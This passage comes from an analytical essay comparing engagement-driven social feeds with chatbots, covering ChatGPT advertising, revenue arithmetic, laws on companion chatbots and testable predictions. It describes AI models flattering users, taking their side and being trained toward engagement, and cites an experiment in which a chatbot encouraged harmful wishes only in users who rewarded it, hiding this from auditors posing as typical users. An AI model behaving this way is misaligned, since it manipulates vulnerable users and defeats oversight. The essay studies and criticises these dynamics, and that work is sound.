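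### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI's executives have defended advertising. The best-known remarks from that week came from Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications and had earlier helped build Facebook's advertising business, in an interview recorded before Hitzig's essay appeared. She said that advertising would be a minority of revenue for "probably forever" and that ChatGPT's advertising would resemble Google's more than Facebook's (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*). Search advertising responds to what people say they want, so a search company can earn money from a short visit.

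The comparison with Google fits an advertisement for meal kits below a recipe, but it fits less well with what Awan described in December. He said that if a user had talked about hiking and a pair of shoes later went on sale, the advertisement might appear during an unrelated conversation about a work email. Facebook's advertising works in much the same way, using what the company knows about people to interest them in something they did not ask for at that moment. Search advertising has its own conflicts, as Microsoft saw when a bug made Bing's results worse and revenue per user rose.

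Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice president of monetisation, gave the company's fullest defence in November, in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. He said that OpenAI ranked user trust first, user value second and advertisers last, and had refused some requests from its advertising partners. He also argued that OpenAI's mission "requires" an advertising business, because far more people need to use ChatGPT than will ever pay for it. Hitzig accepted that free access has to be paid for, but she disputes that advertising is the only way to do it and that a company should police its own rules. Neither Shomair's ranking nor his list of principles is binding on OpenAI.

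### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic, by contrast, said that Claude would remain free of advertising. It argued that ads in conversations would be incompatible with a helpful assistant for work and deep thinking, and mocked the idea in its Super Bowl advertising. Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest" and said that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from business customers, Edwards reported, so the pledge cost it much less than it would have cost OpenAI. The pledge also won users, with daily downloads of Claude peaking at roughly 225,000 in mid-February, more than three times January's roughly 63,000, according to AdExchanger. In *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, Forrester saw little reason to assume the pledge would last, since a company can use an ad-free product to attract customers and change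 its mind later, as Altman did. An ad-free chatbot can still flatter its users, and Anthropic found flattery in Claude's advice on relationships.

Google has put ads into search products that use AI but has been more cautious with its chatbot. It began showing ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December. SE Ranking found ads on about 29% of commercial queries in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. In January 2026, Google insisted that it had no current plans to put ads in the Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*), although Olson wrote the same week that Google was preparing to do so.

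Meta announced that it would use what people type and say to its AI tools to target advertisements on its social networks, except in Britain, the European Union and South Korea. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) notes that Meta excluded subjects such as health, politics and sexual orientation, but that it is unclear how the company will enforce the exclusion. Conversations without advertising can therefore still earn Meta money by helping it predict what users will buy. Meta's AI characters, which it trains for engagement, could supply many such conversations.

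Meta gets nearly all of its revenue from advertising, while OpenAI also sells consumer subscriptions, business products and usage-based access for developers. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, so $1 billion a year in advertising revenue was about $1 per user. Roughly 10.4 million people paying $8 a month for Go would bring in the same $1 billion.

### What one more message is worth

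The effect of a business model on a product depends partly on what the company gains when someone uses it a little more. A simple example shows how this differs between a feed and a chatbot. It uses these assumptions:

- Computing costs 0.2 cents per chatbot message and 0.05 cents per minute of a feed (invented figures).
- The feed shows one advertisement a minute, worth 1 cent (invented).
- A chatbot advertisement is worth 3 cents each time it appears, from a 6% chance of a click at 50 cents. Netpeak's campaigns reached a click rate of 6.27% in October and paid about 49 cents a click in the United States.
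- One message in five is a shopping question, and 26% of those carry an advertisement, so about 5% of all messages do. The first figure is close to Netpeak's estimate for conversations and the second is SE Ranking's.
- Business customers pay 0.5 cents a message (invented).

| One more | Revenue (cents) | Cost (cents) | Gain or loss (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute on a feed | 1.00 | 0.05 | +0.95 |
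| Message from a subscriber | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Average message from a free user who sees advertising | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Shopping question from that user | 0.78 | 0.20 | +0.58 |
| Message a business pays for by use | 0.50 | 0.20 | +0.30 |

An ad-funded feed earns more from every extra minute, whatever the user is looking at. A subscription company loses money on each extra message, which is why such companies set usage limits. But extra messages can also prevent cancellations. For example, a subscriber who pays $20 a month and has a 5% chance of cancelling each month will stay for another 20 months on average and pay $400. If 100 extra messages cost the company 20 cents and cut this month's chance of cancelling to 4%, they save an expected $4, or 1% of $400. If the subscriber would have stayed anyway, the messages only add to the company's costs.

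A subscription gives a company little reason to prolong a conversation but a strong reason to make its product hard to give up. The company collects the same fee whether users stay because the product is useful or because they have become emotionally attached to it. When a business customer pays by use, the seller earns more with every message, but the customer sees the bill and can compare it with the work done.

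Advertising in a chatbot falls between these models. In the example, the average free message loses money while a shopping question makes a profit, so OpenAI would gain more from attracting shoppers than from longer conversations. This supports its claim that it does not need to maximise the time users spend. The result depends heavily on the country and the cost of computing. In India, where Netpeak paid only about 5 cents a click, even a shopping question would earn less than 0.1 cents and cost 0.2 cents.

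Whether OpenAI profits from longer conversations also depends on how many messages carry advertisements. If an advertisement earns 3 cents and the average message costs 0.2 cents, the average message covers its cost once about 6.7% of messages carry one. The example assumes 5%. Advertisements chosen using ChatGPT's memory of a user can appear beside conversations unrelated to shopping, which could raise the share. At 20%, the average message would earn 0.6 cents, and OpenAI would profit from longer conversations on almost any subject, as Facebook does from longer sessions.

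## What the cases share and how chatbots differ

YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, ChatGPT and Meta's AI characters serve different purposes, but managers of all five judged changes partly by how much people used the product. The table compares how each company came to use its measure and what it did when staff warned of harm.

| | YouTube | Facebook | Instagram | ChatGPT | Meta's AI characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
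| Metric adopted | Watch time, 2012 | MSI, 2018 | Time spent, a goal in 2014–15 | Thumbs ratings in training and return visits in tests, 2025 | Days active and messages sent, 2024 |
| Reason given | Longer viewing means happier viewers | Conversation is better for people than passive viewing | Unclear | Ratings and return visits show usefulness | Entertainment, social connection and well-being |
| Commercial condition | Pressure to make a profit | Comments, likes and original posts falling | Teenagers brought in the rest of their households | Fast growth, heavy losses | Rival companion apps with millions of users |
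| Internal warning | Proposal to stop recommending videos "close to the line", 2016 | Memos on outrage and reshares, 2018–19 | Surveys of teenagers, 2019–21 | Testers said the model felt off | Staff reportedly objected to testing romantic role-play on young people |
| Response | Refused | Narrow fixes, with a broad one refused if it cost MSI | Hidden like counts, off by default | Released the model anyway | Rules allowed romantic talk with children |
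| Time until correction | Two to three years | About 18 months for a first fix, nearly three years for wider tests | Nearly seven years for like counts | Days | About a year from launch to new rules |
| What forced it | No single event, but public criticism came first | User surveys, and criticism after the Capitol attack | Settlement with the states | Users' complaints | Questions from Reuters |

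OpenAI corrected ChatGPT's heavy flattery far sooner than YouTube and Facebook corrected their faults, partly because the flattery was easy to see. Any reader could judge ChatGPT's praise for a soggy cereal cafe, but no single Facebook user could tell that reshares were spreading more false stories. The milder flattery in other versions of GPT-4o lasted for months.

### A five-step pattern

Facebook's history suggests a sequence of five steps that might recur elsewhere. The next table marks which steps appear in each case.

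| Step | YouTube | Facebook | Instagram | ChatGPT | AI characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use stalls or competition rises | No | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| The company adopts a measurable proxy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests reward changes that raise the proxy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff report harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Vaguely | Reportedly |
| Managers accept fixes only if use holds | Unclear | Mostly | Mostly | No | Not for teenagers |

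Facebook fits the pattern best, as expected, since it was the case that suggested the pattern. Even so, its focus on engagement seems to have begun more as an honest mistake than as a plan to exploit anger. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook had hoped this focus would bring people closer together. He said the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the change might backfire.

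YouTube does not fit the first part of the pattern. No published evidence suggests that viewing had stalled in 2012, when the company gave up a fifth of its views to adopt a measure it thought was better. Demoting borderline videos in 2019 reduced viewing so little that it does not show whether managers would have accepted a substantial loss.

ChatGPT does not fit this pattern at either the beginning or the end. OpenAI added thumbs ratings to the reward while the number of users was growing quickly, about six months before the "Code Orange" memo warned of competition. It then withdrew a model that had brought users back more often in tests. Meta also accepted lower use when it stopped teenagers from talking to its AI characters, though it did so a week before a trial over Instagram.

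The two middle steps are weak evidence, because almost every large platform, including those that nobody accuses of harm, has measurable goals and runs thousands of tests a year. The pattern therefore depends on whether managers refuse fixes that reduce use. The strongest evidence that they do comes from Meta, which owns three of the five products. Zuckerberg set the condition that a ranking fix must not reduce MSI, and the company chose a weaker demotion of posts rated "bad for the world" and left the option to hide like counts off by default.

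The choice of cases also makes the pattern look stronger, since leaks and lawsuits expose companies that handled a warning badly. Microsoft noticed that worse search results on Bing raised both queries and revenue, and chose a measure that would not reward worse results. That decision is public only because its engineers wrote a paper about it, and similar decisions elsewhere may never have become public.

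### Differences between feeds and chatbots

Meta gets almost all its revenue from advertising, but OpenAI calls advertising only "one pillar" of its business. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads globally and sells GPT-6 Astra models* reports that OpenAI has added Amazon's cloud service as a way to sell its models since its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft ended in April 2026, and is preparing to add Google's. A business that pays for code wants to be told when the code is wrong. If the same model serves businesses and the public, this demand makes the model less likely to drift towards flattery.

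The protection is weaker if a company trains a separate model for the public. Meta did so for its AI characters, and one version was much worse at mathematics than the Llama model it came from. Advertising is also growing. *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a Fortune report that OpenAI was on course for $2.5 billion in advertising bookings for the year, a level Google took about four years to reach. OpenAI said it was exploring "more native" ways for businesses to deal with consumers in ChatGPT, and CNA reported that it had begun testing agents sponsored by businesses. If users talk to such agents inside ChatGPT, the promise that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers will apply to only part of what they read.

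Facebook's ranking changed what other people wrote. Topix, a local news and discussion site, lost 53% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and losses on that scale gave publishers a strong reason to write whatever the feed rewarded. This source of harm is mostly missing from chatbots, because a chatbot writes its own replies. But a chatbot can also compose the sentence most likely to keep a particular person talking, while a feed can show only posts that somebody has written. On balance, this makes an engagement objective more dangerous in a chatbot.

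It may also make correction faster, because an American company will find it harder to use Section 230 as a defence for words its own software wrote. Courts have not yet settled the question.

**Trained behaviour.** Facebook could reduce the influence of angry reactions by changing one number. No single number controls a chatbot's flattery, so engineers have to reduce it through training, which may change other habits too. Nie and colleagues note that engagement is "non-differentiable", meaning that the training procedure cannot calculate how a small change to the model would alter the number of messages people send. Engineers therefore train a reward model as a proxy for engagement. The reward model may misjudge engagement, and engagement may be a poor proxy for the user's interests.

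This makes it harder to repair a chatbot precisely, but not necessarily harder to repair it quickly. OpenAI restored an older model in about a day, while Facebook took three years to set the angry reaction's weight to zero. Outsiders are at a larger disadvantage, because nobody can work out a chatbot's habits by reading its billions of parameters the way a journalist can read a leaked list of weights.

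**Checkable answers.** Developers can train a model on mathematics or code and reward it only when the answer is right or the program runs. Flattery earns no reward on such tasks. Nie and colleagues contrast these "verifiable reward signals" with the ambiguous and subjective goals of social chat. Such training discourages drift where answers can be checked, but it does not prevent drift elsewhere. For example, the flattering version of GPT-4o from April 2025 had been among the best candidates on OpenAI's tests of intelligence.

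Advice about a marriage can't be checked against a correct answer. Anthropic found that about 6% of a million randomly chosen conversations with Claude sought personal guidance, according to Infobae. In a separate review of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, it found that Claude read romance into ordinary exchanges and confidently described users' partners as toxic, narcissistic or abusive. Anthropic said in April that it had adjusted its newer models to stay neutral. The company sells mainly to businesses and carries no advertising, so the lack of a checkable answer can cause such mistakes by itself.

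OpenAI's published rules for its models did not prevent the sycophancy of April 2025, but they let outsiders compare the product with a written standard and see when the company revises it. Meta's standards for its chatbots were internal, and the company removed the passages on romantic talk with children only after Reuters had obtained the standards. Publication makes drift in a company's rules or products easier to prove, but a company can change the metric it uses to decide launches without changing the published text.

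**Private conversations.** Researchers studied feeds with browser extensions that recorded and reordered posts. With chatbots, they can put the same question to many models, as Cheng and colleagues did with 11, so common faults are easier to find than on a feed. Rare faults are harder to find. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to encourage harmful wishes only in the 2% of users who rewarded it, so an auditor posing as a typical user would have seen nothing wrong. Simulated accounts also lack the months of memory that real ones have. A court with one user's transcript may see more of what happened in that case than researchers can see across millions of users.

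### Market pressure and managers' choices

One explanation for drift is that competition leaves managers little choice. If people move to whichever service holds their attention best, a company that restrains itself loses users to its competitors. The terms of Meta's settlement with the states support this. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a default block between midnight and 6 a.m. If other platforms accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026).

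Competition also shapes how long Meta's commitments last. The time limit and night block last five years, or ten if other platforms join, while the remaining requirements last ten years regardless, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026). The terms that depend on rivals are those that reduce use most directly. Meta (2026) also tied the conditional part of its payment to YouTube and TikTok adopting a one-hour limit, a night mode and age checks. Meta may have wanted its rivals to share the burden, but that would also be a response to competition.

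Competition cannot explain why companies delayed fixes that barely hurt their business, as Facebook did with angry reactions and YouTube did with borderline videos. Someone must have chosen to wait, or at least not to find out how much a fix would hurt the business.

Comparing rivals should help to separate the two explanations, but rivals are seldom in the same position. Anthropic rejected advertising, but it had much less to gain from it than OpenAI did. Makers of companion chatbots are a closer comparison. All of them wanted more engagement, but Chai trained on its users' behaviour while Meta relied mainly on paid annotators, and Character.AI announced a ban on teenagers before Meta paused their access. Judging from this small sample, how a company earns its money influences its goals more than its managers do, while managers have more influence over its methods, its limits and how quickly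 it corrects problems.

Flattery may also arise without either cause. Enrique Cortés-Rello, an AI specialist, told the Mexican business magazine Expansión that there was no evidence that companies had designed models to keep people hooked. He thought models had learned to please from human writing, because people like to please one another. His explanation fits the finding that models from many companies take the user's side, but it does not account for GPT-4o becoming more flattering after OpenAI changed its reward.

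*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, voters and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, institutions can serve people less well and still function. Companies and states that hand more decisions to AI will tend to outcompete those that hold back, so people could lose influence even if nobody intends it and no AI system rebels.

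The warning from the feeds fits this argument imperfectly. YouTube and Facebook needed their users throughout, because only users could watch the advertisements, yet the companies' objectives still diverged from users' interests. If that can happen while companies depend on people, it could get worse when they depend on them less. But that dependence also gave people ways to push back. They complained, sued, left and elected the attorneys general who took Meta to court, and companies that needed people had to respond.

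Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, questioned whether the decline would go so far if developers could make each AI system do what its designers intend without much extra cost. People could then, he argued, rely on capable AI advisers to notice when an institution was working against them. But Meta's engineers intended their characters to be engaging, so a character that keeps a lonely person talking all night may be doing what its designers wanted. Greenblatt's condition would protect users only if they also had advisers built to serve them.

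A second objection is that governments can change the rules under which companies compete. The Meta settlement suggests that a company will accept a limit more readily if its rivals face the same one.

### Laws on chatbots' engagement features

California came close to regulating the objective itself. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the July 2025 draft of Senate Bill (SB) 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The draft also targeted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, the principle behind slot machines, and would have required independent audits. The committee noted that Character.AI's users spent an average of about two hours a day on it, comparable to TikTok.

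The law that Governor Gavin Newsom approved that October contains none of those requirements. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires companies to have a protocol for suicidal users and, at least every three hours, to remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The draft clause would have been hard to enforce because a good answer also encourages people to come back, so a court would have had to decide which kinds of encouragement were improper.

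In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, which replaced the earlier rules for minors. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* lists default settings that only a parent can change: no push notifications, a limit of one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, and no lasting memory of conversations, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. Companies must establish users' ages or apply the protections to everyone, so not knowing which users are children no longer exempts them. The law also restricts targeted advertising, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reported that OpenAI publicly supported the law.

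These settings limit what a company can gain from an engagement objective, but they don't forbid the objective. Suppose a teenager talks to a chatbot for three hours a day on four days a week, 12 hours in all. A two-hour daily limit cuts this to eight hours, but the company could recover all 12 if the teenager came on six days. The ban on notifications removes one of the easiest ways to prompt those extra visits.

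A companion law on social media, Assembly Bill 1709, addresses motive more directly. It bars children under 16 from features "intended to maximize engagement that foreseeably lead to compulsive use", as quoted in The Standard's *California enacts new curbs on social media for children*. Under that wording, a memo naming time spent as the launch metric could become important evidence of intent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the bill "a massive privacy and free speech nightmare".

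Australia's government accepted comments on a draft online safety law for two weeks in September 2026. In October the lower house added a clause on chatbots that imitate emotional closeness and lead a child to depend on them "in place of human relationships", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). Both conditions must apply, so a warm chatbot that does not replace a child's friends would be lawful. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that the clause does not ban children from using chatbots.

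Parliament passed an amended bill in late November. Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* gives the maximum fine as 5% of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is higher, but does not mention the chatbot clause in its account of the final vote. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* reports that companies must also cover "addictive tools" in annual risk assessments. The opposition objected that the law rests on "undefined concepts of harm". That criticism applies strongly to the chatbot clause, because a regulator would have to show that the software, rather than shyness or bullying, had led a child to withdraw from other people.

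China's rules come closest to addressing sycophancy directly. They prohibit AI companions that "excessively cater to users" or induce emotional dependence, according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* (2026). California's time limits and Australia's intimacy clause protect only minors, though several people in the lawsuits against OpenAI were adults.

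### Predictions and what would count against them

If the history of feeds is a useful guide to chatbots, it should support testable predictions. The thresholds below are arbitrary, but setting them now prevents anyone from changing them later.

| If this happens | The precedent predicts | This would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The number of daily ChatGPT users stops growing for six months | The next default model flatters people more on independent tests | Use stalls and the tests show no increase |
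| Advertising exceeds a quarter of OpenAI's revenue | Advertisements reach a larger share of conversations, and OpenAI relaxes its rules on sensitive topics or targeting again | A year later, neither has changed |
| A company finds that a safety change reduces return visits by more than 1% | It narrows the change, makes it optional or waits for legal pressure | It makes the full change the default and keeps it for a year without such pressure |
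| Two chatbots have similar abilities, but only one relies on advertising | The one with advertising takes the user's side more often | Several releases show no consistent gap |
| Developers continue to train mainly on checkable tasks | Flattery falls faster in factual answers than in relationship advice | It falls equally fast in both |
| A law imposes the same limit on all rivals | Companies that would not adopt the limit alone accept it | They oppose the law as strongly as a limit on themselves alone |
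| A chatbot harms a small group of users | The public learns of it from a leak, a lawsuit or a journalist | The company publishes results for that group first |

The drop in flattery after the Code Orange memo is only weak evidence against the first of these predictions, because weekly users were still increasing. OpenAI's support for Adam's Law fits the prediction about shared limits. The trade group TechNet's opposition to both SB 243 and the law on addictive feeds does not fit it, although a trade group may take a harder line than some of its members. Before any family had sued it over a suicide, OpenAI published research with MIT Media Lab showing that the heaviest users fared worst, which is a partial counterexample to the last prediction.

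Independent researchers can check the predictions about flattery by giving each new model the same set of quarrels and factual mistakes. They need to test the version that ordinary users receive, with memory switched on, because the model a company sells to developers may behave differently. The prediction about safety changes is harder to check because doing so requires A/B test results, which companies rarely publish. Public knowledge of Project Daisy and the "bad for the world" experiments came from internal documents.
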